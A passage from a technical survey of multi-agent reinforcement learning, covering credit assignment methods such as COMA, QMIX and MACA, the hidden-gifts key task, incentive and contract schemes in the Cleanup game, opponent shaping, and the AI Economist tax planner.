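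To compare the methods, Rashid and colleagues built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 StarCraft II battles with up to 27 learning agents. QMIX had the highest average win rate. VDN and even agents that learned independently also did significantly better than COMA. Rashid and colleagues attribute COMA's weaker results to lower data efficiency, because it can learn only from games played with its current policies, while the other three can reuse old games.

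### Credit for pairs and larger groups

COMA varies one agent's action at a time, so it has the same redundancy problem as any measure of marginal contribution. Suppose a team gets a reward of 10 for putting out a fire, either of its two agents can do so alone, and each fights the fire half the time. When both fight it, each gets a credit of 0 because the other would have put it out anyway.

Shapley values address this by considering smaller groups as well. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a central critic, then divides its prediction among the agents according to each one's marginal contribution to every subset of the team. Larger teams require sampling, and sampled values can give two interchangeable agents different credit. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) applies the same rule over time, treating the successive actions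 in an episode as the players, so their credits add up to the effect of the whole sequence.

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a less computationally intensive method called MACA. It computes three baselines. The first averages over the agent's own actions, as in COMA, the second over the actions of the whole team, and the third over the actions of the agent and the teammates whose behaviour seems most closely connected to its own. The critic's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it relates one agent to another, determine which teammates are included in the third. MACA then subtracts a weighted mix of the three baselines and learns the mixing weights during training.

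In the fire example, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two agents treats the fire, so the baseline for the pair is 7.5. Each agent then gets a credit of 2.5 instead of 0.

Zhao and Xie put MACA and the competing methods into the same training framework, MAPPO, which limits how far each update can change a policy. MAPPO's standard baseline averages over all agents' actions, so it gives every agent the same credit. The table shows win rates in five of the eleven StarCraft II battles, averaged over five training runs. The last four come from a newer, more random version of the benchmark.

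| Battle | MACA | MAPPO | QMIX's mixing | VDN's sum | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.0% | 75.2% | 24.5% | 67.0% | 0.9% |
| Protoss, 5 a side | 79.0% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| Protoss, 10 a side | 75.8% | 53.0% | 33.0% | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| Terran, 10 a side | 75.0% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 33.1% | 2.5% |
| Zerg, 10 a side | 62.9% | 39.8% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 1.0% |

MACA beat the next best method by 17 to 35 points in all six battles of the newer benchmark. In easier battles the gap often disappeared, and with 25 marines a side both MACA and MAPPO won more than 99% of the time. A better network explains little of the gain. When Zhao and Xie gave MAPPO's baseline the same type of critic as MACA, MAPPO won 79.2% of the five-marine battles and 55.8% of the ten-a-side Protoss battles, only slightly more than before.

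The gap between MAPPO and COMA is harder to explain. MAPPO, which doesn't try to distinguish the agents, won about half the Protoss battles, while COMA, which is designed to distinguish them, won almost none. In theory COMA's baseline should be less noisy, since it removes the effect of the teammates' choices. Zhao and Xie also found that the individual baseline was nearly useless alone but valuable in MACA's mix, where removing it lowered performance by 9 points in one battle and 14 in another. They cite an argument that COMA's agents have a known problem in team learning, in which they come to favor actions that work tolerably with any teammate over actions that work best with a well-coordinated one. Errors in the learned critic could also explain the gap.

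### The same action against different baselines

For training, the choice of baseline affects mainly how noisy the credit is. It matters much more when people use credit to judge an agent. In the soldier example, the credit for the same two actions varies widely with the baseline:

| Baseline | Value | Credit for attacking | Credit for retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retreat | 4 | 6 | 0 |
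| Choose at random | 7 | 3 | −3 |
| The soldier's own policy | 8.5 | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Always attack | 10 | 0 | −6 |

Attacking is better by 6 in every row, and a learning agent needs only that difference. But a report on the battle could describe a retreating soldier as harmless or as the cause of a heavy loss, depending on the row.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) is a tool for such reports. It replaces one agent's actions for a whole episode with those of a baseline policy, uses a model learned from past episodes to predict how everything else would respond, and subtracts the predicted outcome from the real one to get the agent's credit. Weinberg applied it to ten agents in four small environments, using random behaviour as the baseline, and seven received negative credit. In a hunting game, two predators together scored 0. Replacing one with a random agent raised the score to 8.33, so its credit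 was −8.33, while its partner's was 3.33.

The agents followed simple hand-set rules instead of trained policies. A negative score means only that random behaviour would have done better than those rules, so these scores do not show that seven agents harmed their teams in any absolute sense. Weinberg mentions inaction and earlier policies as other possible baselines but ran only the random one. The paper is also inconsistent about the signs. Its results list all three agents in a navigation task as harmful, but its discussion describes effects of the same size as beneficial.

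Shapley values also depend on the baseline, because it determines what an "absent" agent does. In Weinberg's grid game, the two agents' Shapley values of 4.87 and 5.33 add up to 10.20, which is how much better the pair did than two random agents. A different baseline would change the total to be divided.

### Two doors and one key

A helpful act can also be invisible to the agent it helps. Malenfant and Richards (2026) built a small task around this problem in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They named it after Manitokan, a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains in which people left goods at effigies for whoever came next.

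Two agents move around a four-by-four grid that contains one key and a door for each agent. An agent that opens its own door earns 0.5. When both doors are open, each agent earns another 1.0 and the episode ends; otherwise it ends after 150 steps. The first agent to open its door therefore has to drop the key so that the other can use it. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner has already used it.

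The task is not a social dilemma, because an agent whose door is open has no further use for the key and loses nothing by dropping it. The task is hard because dropping the key is rewarded only if the partner then finds it, reaches its door and opens it. If an untrained partner manages this after one drop in twenty, a drop is worth 0.05 on average, compared with 0.5 for opening one's own door. The partner also gets no practice at opening its door while the other agent keeps the key.

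Malenfant and Richards tested nine methods, including COMA, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. They trained each with ten random seeds, running 32 copies of the environment in parallel for 10,000 episodes. Under all nine methods, the trained agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random, which succeeded in only a few percent of episodes. MAPPO's agents learned to open their own doors but almost never dropped the key. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX and two related methods stopped dropping the key altogether, and either held on to it or avoided it. COMA's training became unstable, which Malenfant and Richards trace to its counterfactual baseline.

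Part of this failure may have little to do with teamwork. VDN, QMIX and the two related methods all build on Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value. When Malenfant and Richards gave a single agent one key and one door, standard Q-learning never succeeded more than 50% of the time, even after an extensive search for better settings. Policy-gradient methods, which directly make rewarded actions more likely, solved this simpler version. The result for VDN and QMIX is therefore weaker evidence about hidden help than the result for MAPPO.

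### Why remembering an action helped

Malenfant and Richards then retested some of the methods with more information. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference, and all the retested methods stayed below random play. Telling each agent its own previous action helped only the simplest method, plain policy-gradient agents that each had their own critic. These agents opened both doors much more often than random agents, although their success varied a lot.

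The agents already had a recurrent network that carried information from step to step, but it had no direct record of their actions. With the previous action as an input, an agent could remember that it had dropped the key and connect this with the reward that arrived many steps later. One previous action was enough, and eight worked about as well, but when Malenfant and Richards shuffled the order of those eight, success fell almost to zero.

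It is less clear why COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed when given the same information. Malenfant and Richards suggest that MAPPO's limit on policy changes may be a poor fit for a reward whose availability keeps changing as the partner learns. QMIX still had the weakness of Q-learning. COMA is the most puzzling case because it closely resembles the simple method that succeeded. However, COMA drew its training data from a buffer ten times as large, so it may have learned partly from outdated behaviour, although it is designed to learn only from current behaviour.

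### Correcting for a partner that is also learning

To make the simple agents more reliable, Malenfant and Richards split agent i's objective into two parts:

J(θᵢ) = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ,ₜ] + E[γᵀ r_c].

Here θᵢ stands for the adjustable parameters of the agent's policy, rᵢ,ₜ is the agent's individual reward at step t, and r_c is the collective reward at the final step T. The discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

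The standard derivation of a policy-gradient update treats rewards as fixed, so their derivatives are zero. Malenfant and Richards argue that this does not hold for r_c, because its arrival depends on a partner whose policy is changing. They estimate the missing derivative by weighting the collective reward by the log-probability of the partner's final action, differentiating, and dividing by the average weight. Putting the result back into the standard update gives

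∇J(θᵢ) = E[Qᵢ ∇ log πᵢ + Ψ ∇ᵢ∇ⱼ J_c], with Ψ = 1 / E[log πⱼ].

The first term is the ordinary update. In the second term, J_c is the collective part of the objective, and the double derivative describes how changing agent i's policy alters what its partner j learns about the collective reward.

Computing this term requires access to the partner's policy. Malenfant and Richards therefore also tried a version called self-correction, in which each agent uses its own policy instead, on the grounds that both agents have the same best policy. In practice, the agent calculates an extra update from the collective reward alone and scales it according to how likely it was to take its final action.

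The derivation is fairly loose because it assumes that the episode succeeded and that the weight and the reward are independent, which is doubtful when the reward arrives because an agent has just opened the last door. The experiments provide better support. Over 26,000 episodes, agents with and without the correction all reached fairly high success rates, but those with self-correction were the most consistent, even compared with those that used the partner's policy. Methods in which agents explicitly model each other's learning reached similar median success, but less consistently. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key, which suggests that the term affects cooperation. Malenfant and Richards also report a correlation of 0.996 between the term's size and collective success, but this is weak evidence because the term is calculated from the collective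 reward.

Self-correction works only if the agent can distinguish the collective part of its reward from the individual part. That was easy here because the two parts had different sizes. If a team received a single combined score, someone would first need to separate the two parts.

### How far the result generalises

Malenfant and Richards acknowledge that a tiny grid is a special case. Agents with richer observations and more frequent rewards might more easily connect an act with its result, although the extra detail could also mislead them. Agents that can talk could agree in advance to leave the key, and networks with longer memories might do better than those in the experiment.

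The methods can coordinate agents under other conditions, as in Zhao and Xie's StarCraft tests, where MAPPO won between 40% and 99% of the battles. But under the standard StarCraft reward, agents are rewarded for damage throughout the battle, so they get an immediate signal for a useful shot. In the shared-key task, an agent that drops a key for its partner gets no signal until the partner has opened its door. The central networks in StarCraft also receive information about every unit on the map during training. In the shared-key task they received only the agents' own small views, so they had no information about a key that lay outside both.

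On the other hand, the failure is more striking because the task is so small. Two agents with six actions each should be an easy case, and they had no conflict of interest. Even the successful agents did worse when they alternated who moved first between episodes, and they almost never succeeded when the first mover was random.

Malenfant and Richards also left out MACA, whose baselines cover pairs of agents, and ran only the simple policy-gradient agents for the full 26,000 episodes. Giving the specialised methods the same training time and a view of the whole grid would show how much of their failure comes from the hidden act itself.

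## Agents that learn to reward one another in the Cleanup game

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game in which agents give up reward to help the group, unlike in the shared-key task, where an agent loses nothing by dropping the key. Five agents share a grid with an apple field and, some distance away, a river. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and no other action gives any reward. At each step, a new piece of waste appears in the river with 50% probability, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. They stop growing once waste covers 40% of the river, and every episode starts just above that level. Each agent can clear waste with a beam, but has to leave the apples to use it.

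As long as some agents clean, each of the others gets more reward by staying in the field. If every agent stays there, no apples grow and no agent gets any reward. Standard learners do badly because cleaning brings no immediate reward, and most of the resulting apples go to other agents. An agent can also fine another, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's, but a fine does not increase the reward for cleaning.

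A designer could remove the dilemma by rewarding every agent for the total number of apples. But if the agents have different owners, each owner would have to let its agent work for the others' benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that self-interested parties may not agree to this. Hughes and colleagues note that owners may also want to keep their agents' rewards private.

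Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding each agent for its own apples plus a fraction of everyone else's, and the group's total rose. But in every Cleanup solution that scored more than 20, at least one agent ended with nothing, so its owner would have little reason to take part.

### Guilt, envy and influence

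Hughes and colleagues let each agent keep its own reward but add an aversion to inequality, an idea that economists use to explain why people in experiments share money they could keep. Agent i's reward becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is the reward from the game, N is the number of agents, and eᵢ is a running total of agent i's rewards in which older ones fade. The α term works like envy of agents that are ahead, and the β term like guilt towards agents that are behind. Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have none. With β = 0.05, guilt costs the leader 0.5 at every step while the gap lasts. With α = 5, envy costs each of the others 12.5.

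In Cleanup, guilt helped but envy did not. A guilty agent soon learns that cleaning lets the others eat, which narrows the gap between its rewards and theirs. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned steadily. The guilt penalty starts while the agent is eating more than the others, well before waste stops the apples from growing, so the agent does not have to learn the delayed effect of waste on apples. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, the benefit disappeared. But agents without guilt can easily exploit guilty ones, and the method needed a population made up largely of guilty agents.

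Jaques and colleagues instead reward an agent for changing what others do. Agent k's bonus is

cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

where p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of agent j's actions after agent k's actual action, and p(aⱼ | sⱼ) averages them over the actions k might have taken. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If j would head for the river half the time on average, but does so 90% of the time after what k did, the bonus is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If k's action makes no difference, the bonus is zero. COMA averages over an agent's possible actions in a similar way, but to measure their effect on the team's reward.

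In one Cleanup run, the agent with this bonus learned to move only when it was going for an apple. Others could then tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their own view, and an agent at the river could tell when there were none yet. The table gives the group's final score in Cleanup under each reward, as Jaques and colleagues report it:

| Reward | Score | What training needs from other agents |
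|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | nothing |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | their rewards |
| Influence through actions | 190 | their policies |
| Influence through messages | 166 | their policies |
| Influence, using a learned model of the others | 392 | their actions |

Only the version with a learned model beat inequity aversion, but it also requires the least from the other agents. It is unclear why it did so much better than the versions with direct access to the others' policies. The bonus also rewards influence whether or not it does any good. An agent that blocks a teammate's path influences that teammate too, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative.

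### Paying the agent that cleans

Inequity aversion and the influence bonus both change an agent's objective, so an owner must choose to build them in. Yang and colleagues instead let agents reward one another, in a method called Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO). Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of the other agents.

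Standard reinforcement learning has trouble with the simpler approach of adding "give a reward" to an agent's list of actions. It evaluates an action by the rewards that follow in the same episode, but a reward given to another agent starts to work only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later.

Yang and colleagues built a small game called Escape Room to isolate the difficulty. In the two-player version, an agent earns 10 by going through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 if it pulls the lever or goes to a closed door. The best total is therefore 10 − 1 = 9, but the agent at the lever ends with −1 and would have had 0 by staying where it was, so it benefits from pulling only if the other agent gives it a reward of more than 1. With three players, two of whom must pull, the best total is 10 − 2 = 8.

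LIO repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each recipient j gets its reward from the game plus any payments.
2. Each recipient updates its policy parameters from θⱼ to θ′ⱼ = θⱼ + β Σₜ Gⱼ,ₜ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ,ₜ). Here β is the learning rate and Gⱼ,ₜ is everything the recipient collected from step t onwards, including payments.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts the parameters ηᵢ of its incentive function to raise Jᵢ, its own reward from the game in the new episode, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first one.

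Payments can affect Jᵢ only by changing the recipients' policies, so the gradient, leaving out the cost, is

∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) · (∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ).

The term ∂θ′ⱼ/∂ηᵢ is the effect of the payments on what recipient j learned, and ∂Jᵢ/∂θ′ⱼ is the effect of j's new policy on the giver's return.

A simplified Escape Room shows how this works. One agent always goes to the door and offers a second agent a reward η for pulling the lever, which the second agent does with probability p. The second agent's expected return is p(η − 1), so one learning step with step size β changes p to p′ = p + β(η − 1). The first agent's expected return is then 10p′ − (1 − p′) = 11p′ − 1. Raising η by one unit raises p′ by β and therefore this return by 11β. This gradient is positive, so the first agent keeps raising η. Once η exceeds 1, the second agent learns to pull the lever.

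Yang and colleagues use the same algebra to prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Each agent therefore learns to reward its partner more for cooperating and less for defecting until the difference exceeds 1.

In Escape Room, LIO agents came close to the best totals of 9 and 8 over 20 runs. Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended with negative totals. Agents with a "pay" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs.

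Yang and colleagues then tried LIO on a smaller version of Cleanup, with 50-step episodes and two agents that could see the whole map. One agent cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair collected significantly more apples than inequity-averse agents or ordinary learners, and came close to the level of a central controller trained on the joint reward. The ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then wasted effort competing for the apples. Because this game was much smaller, the results do not show how LIO would compare with the five-agent scores in the table.

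For most of training, the harvester gave its partner much larger rewards for removing waste than for firing the beam and missing. Late in training it mistakenly rewarded misses too, probably because its partner had stopped missing and the harvester no longer saw examples of misses.

### A planner with the same look-ahead

Two years earlier, *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) had used almost the same gradient to train a planning agent that takes no part in the game. The planner observes two learners and adds rewards or penalties of up to 3 to their payoffs, based on how these will affect the learners' next learning step. Its objective is to increase the sum of the learners' original payoffs, whereas a LIO agent's is to increase its own return.

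Baumann and colleagues tested it on three two-player games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays whatever the partner does. In Chicken it pays only against a cooperator, and in Stag Hunt only against a defector. The table shows how likely both players were to cooperate at the end of training:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
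| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner switched off after 4,000 episodes | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that has to estimate values | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

In Stag Hunt, the planner is needed only until the players cooperate, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. In the other two games, at least one player gains by defecting once the planner is gone.

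Keeping the planner on need not mean handing out many rewards and penalties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to penalising defection when cooperation became common. Because hardly anyone defected by then, the extra rewards and penalties fell towards zero, but the players still needed the prospect of a penalty to keep cooperating.

The planner was much less reliable when it had to estimate the value of the players' policies from the games it observed, as most real planners would have to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it handed out over four times as much per round and achieved far less cooperation.

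*IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) uses a central planner that sets incentives without predicting the learners' next step. The planner records the agents' actions and rewards, and estimates from these records which action is best for the group and which is best for each agent. It then adjusts the incentives until the two actions are the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0, any added reward above 1 for cooperating makes it the best action for each agent. The planner needs no access to the agents' policies or learning rules, and it learns to give incentives only where an agent's interest differs from the group's.

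Guresti and colleagues compared IQ-Flow with ID, a centralized version of LIO. In an Escape Room with five players, two of whom must pull the lever, both methods reached the best total of 28, but IQ-Flow got there sooner. With ten players and five needed at the lever, IQ-Flow reached the best total of 45. They could not get ID to work in that game, although its developers had reported that it reached 45. In two-player Cleanup, IQ-Flow matched agents trained on a shared reward, and ID came close. ID also rewarded the harvester, which needed no incentive to eat apples.

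Training on the joint reward gives only an estimate of the upper bound on performance, although Guresti and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, treat it as the bound itself. When Guresti and colleagues trained the incentives first, froze them, and let new agents learn under them, the new agents learned faster than agents with a shared reward and ended with more apples. One likely reason is that each agent's reward then depends more on its own behaviour, which was also the difference reward's advantage over the team reward in the bar problem.

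IQ-Flow still depends on more control over the agents than its description suggests. Performance in Cleanup became erratic late in training, and Guresti and colleagues stabilised it by resetting the agents every 1,000 episodes. A planner cannot reset agents it does not own. The planner also needs to know every agent's reward, which private owners may not want to disclose.

### Who pays for the incentives

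A LIO agent is penalized very little, if at all, for the rewards it gives. The penalty in step 4 is the total reward given multiplied by a coefficient α, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.0001 in Cleanup. Giving a reward of 2, the maximum there, therefore counts as 0.0002 against the giver, while the recipient gets the full 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they set α to 0, and their proof also leaves the penalty out.

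They kept the coefficient small because a larger one can push all payments to zero before anyone has learned to respond to them. In the simplified Escape Room, with a learning rate of 0.01, the gradient in favour of paying more is 11 × 0.01 = 0.11. If the other agent pulls the lever 30% of the time, raising the offer by one unit reduces the giver's reward by 0.3 on average. When this reduction is counted in full, it outweighs the 0.11, and the giver lowers its offer. This happens because the calculation includes the whole payment but only the benefit of one small learning step. If the giver instead kept paying 1.5 until the other agent always pulled the lever, it would then earn 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 in every episode.

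Agents can therefore benefit from rewarding one another even when LIO can't learn to do so at a realistic cost. Yang and colleagues suggest adapting the cost during training and looking ahead over several updates. Baumann and colleagues also used a small cost coefficient, 0.0002, but their redistribution test is more reassuring because the planner achieved 91.4% mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though every unit it gave one player had to come from the other.

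### Contracts that an agent can refuse

Recipients in LIO cannot refuse rewards from other agents. A recipient might have reason to refuse them, even though they are never negative, because they change what it learns. Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learner came to cooperate while the LIO agent defected, so the learner received −3 from the game and the LIO agent received 0, whereas mutual defection would have given each of them −2. Their combined payoff rose from −4 to −3, and in the learner's training, the LIO agent's rewards made up for the learner's lower payoff. But if the learner's owner cared only about the game's own payoffs, the LIO agent had in effect trained the learner to work against its owner.

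In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto the contract, in which case they play the original game. If all accept, it binds them for the whole game. Whatever one agent gains from a transfer, another loses, so agents can no longer reward others at almost no loss to themselves.

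In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could require a defector to transfer 1.5 units of reward to a cooperator. When one agent defects and the other cooperates, the payoffs of 0 and −3 become −1.5 each. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. An agent gets −1 rather than −1.5 if its partner cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if its partner defects. Both agents should sign, because they get −1 each with the contract and −2 each without it.

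Christoffersen and colleagues study games in which every agent can see the full state. They prove that if one agent proposes the contract and can choose from a rich enough set, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats maximises the agents' total reward. The proposer has to offer each of the others at least what it would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so its own reward is highest when the total is highest.

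By the same argument, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the whole gain. Suppose two agents would get 2 and 3 without a contract and could get 12 between them with one. If the first agent makes the proposal, it offers the second 3 and keeps 9. The second agent's right to refuse ensures only that it does no worse than it would without a contract. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because the total is then no longer guaranteed to be the maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers instead, though this may lower the total.

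In Christoffersen and colleagues' version of Cleanup, a contract sets a payment of between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste an agent removes, and the other agents split the payment. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents. Standard learning algorithms had trouble with contracts in the larger groups, apparently because agents settled on which contracts to propose before they had learned how to act under them. The researchers therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, and only then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. Groups trained this way did at least as well as a central controller trained on the total reward. They also did better than selfish learners and than agents that could make voluntary gifts but could not commit to them in advance.

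These contracts leave two practical problems. Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the form of each contract by hand, so someone has to know that cleaning is the behaviour to reward. The agents also cannot break a contract, because the program changes their rewards automatically. Contracts between real owners would need a court or a payment system to enforce them, and a reliable record of who cleaned what.

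### Shaping a partner without knowing how it learns

In LIO, the giver also needs information about how recipients learn. Yang and colleagues tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version solved Escape Room more slowly, and each agent still needed access to the others' observations and rewards. It also assumed that the others learned by reinforcement.

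LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to influence what other agents learn. Most opponent shaping works through ordinary game moves instead of payments. An early method called LOLA also calculates the opponent's next update, so it requires the opponent's learning rule. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, show that language models can shape opponents without knowing this rule. They trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to play repeated games against each other. One copy updated after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and had a running count of past outcomes in its prompt. It could therefore learn from experience how its moves in one game affected its opponent's behaviour in later ones.

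In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, whereas the shaper steered its opponent into outcomes it could exploit. It did the same in Chicken and in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Stag Hunt and a cooperative variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping raised the joint payoff. The shaper was maximising its own return in all of these games, so whether the group benefits depends on whether the shaper gains more by cooperating with its partner than by exploiting it.

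Exploitation may become harder when both agents can shape each other. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced. Under two different training algorithms, the agents learned to cooperate with each other without transferring rewards or having a model of how the other agent learned.

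Weis and colleagues traced this to a sequence of steps and reproduced each one. Playing against many fixed strategies teaches an agent to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it. This makes the agent vulnerable to extortion, in which a partner cooperates just enough to make cooperation the agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. When they froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortionate agents against each other, and each pushed the other to cooperate until both did.

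This cooperation depended on the training conditions. Agents that played only against other learners ended up defecting. So did agents that were told at the start of each game whom they were facing, because they no longer had to work this out from their partner's moves. That could be a problem outside the laboratory, where agents often know whose agent they are dealing with. The experiment also had only two players, each with two possible moves. In Cleanup, an agent in the apple field would have to work out which of four others was leaving the river dirty, and it could not withhold apples from that agent without reducing the harvest for everyone else.

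## Planners that set taxes and redistribution for a whole population

A planner with the power to tax can set one rule for the whole population, observe the group outcome and adjust the rule, without having to identify the agent that is leaving the river dirty. Two projects have trained neural networks to do this. Salesforce's AI Economist learned income tax rates for simulated workers, and DeepMind's Democratic AI learned to divide an investment fund in a way that human players would vote for.

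### A small economy with an income tax

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulated economy and its planner. The revised preprint (2021) and journal article (2022) changed both the economy and the comparisons, which is why the published gains differ.

In the later versions, four or ten agents move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade them for coins on an open market, and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and pays its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's fixed skill. Every action also costs labour, from 0.05 for a trade to 2.1 for a house. Agent i's utility is

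uᵢ = (Cᵢ^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − Lᵢ, with η = 0.23,

where Cᵢ is its coins and Lᵢ its accumulated labour. The exponent makes each extra coin worth less than the one before: about 0.35 to an agent with 100 coins and 0.20 to an agent with 1,000. Agents learn to specialise without any instruction to do so. The least skilled gather materials and sell them, and the most skilled buy materials and build.

An episode lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner picks a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. The same rates apply to every agent. At the end of the year, the program collects the tax and splits the revenue equally among all agents. The planner observes coins, materials and market prices, but not the agents' skill.

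Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two versions of welfare:

- **Equality times productivity.** Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini, which is 0 when one agent has everything. (The apple game's version bottoms out at 1/N.)
- **Inverse-income-weighted utility.** This is a weighted average of the agents' utilities, with weights proportional to 1/Cᵢ, so an agent with 100 coins counts ten times as much as an agent with 1,000. The later versions call it "utilitarian", although a standard utilitarian sum weights everyone equally.

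The first measure leaves out labour entirely. If agents worked twice as hard for the same coins, it would not change.

### Learning on two levels

The agents learn to maximise their own utility under the current taxes, and the planner learns which taxes raise welfare given how the agents respond. Each side's learning changes the problem the other faces. If the planner sets random high rates early on, inexperienced agents can learn that work doesn't pay, after which no tax schedule looks better to the planner than any other.

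Zheng and colleagues therefore staged the training:

1. The agents learn without taxes for 50 million steps (their table of settings gives 25 million). The cost of labour rises gradually, because an agent that paid full cost while still clumsy would learn to do nothing.
2. Taxes come in under a cap on the marginal rate, which rises from 10% to 100% over 27 million steps. A bonus for randomness keeps the planner's rates varied, so the agents practise under many different schedules.
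3. The bonus shrinks and the planner begins to optimise, while the agents keep learning. This phase runs to about 1 billion steps.

In the journal version, welfare fell while the taxes were still random and began to rise around 30 million steps. When the bonus shrank too quickly, the planner did not improve, partly because the agents' mistakes distorted the welfare figures it was learning from.

### The formula the planner had to beat

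The strongest comparison was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez for the optimal marginal tax rate at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)·e(z)).

G(z) is the average weight that the welfare measure gives to people earning more than z. A lower G(z) raises the tax rate. a(z) is the ratio of the income earned around z, where the tax discourages work, to the number of people above z, who pay the tax without being discouraged at the margin. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.4, a = 2 and e = 0.87, the formula gives a rate of 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.74), or 26%. If e is 3, the rate drops to 9%.

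Saez's formula assumes that each person makes one decision and that nobody's decision affects anyone else's income. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in an economy of 100 workers where both assumptions hold. The taxes it learned closely matched those from the formula, and welfare did not differ significantly between the two. This is good evidence that the training works in a case where the right answer is known.

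The assumption fails in the trading economy. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins went up, the most skilled agent bought fewer materials. Prices and trade fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although they never earned enough to pay that rate. A standard regression of income on tax rates gave an elasticity of 0.87, but the Saez taxes produced the most welfare when calculated with an elasticity of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of this mismatch to such interactions between agents.

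### How large the gains were

| Version | Economy | Welfare measure | Gain over Saez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 agents, trading | Equality × productivity | 16% |
| 2022 | 4 agents, trading | Equality × productivity | over 12% |
| 2022 | 10 agents, trading | Equality × productivity | 8.6% |
| 2022 | 4 agents, trading | Inverse-income-weighted utility | over 8% |
| 2022 | 10 agents, trading | Inverse-income-weighted utility | 2% |
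| 2022 | 100 agents, one decision each | Inverse-income-weighted utility | no significant difference |

The 2020 comparison used an elasticity estimated by regression. The later versions searched for the elasticity that worked best, which made Saez a stronger baseline and probably explains part of the drop from 16% to 12%. The economy also changed, so the two figures are not directly comparable. In 2020, for example, skills and starting places were assigned at random, while later each skill level had a fixed starting place.

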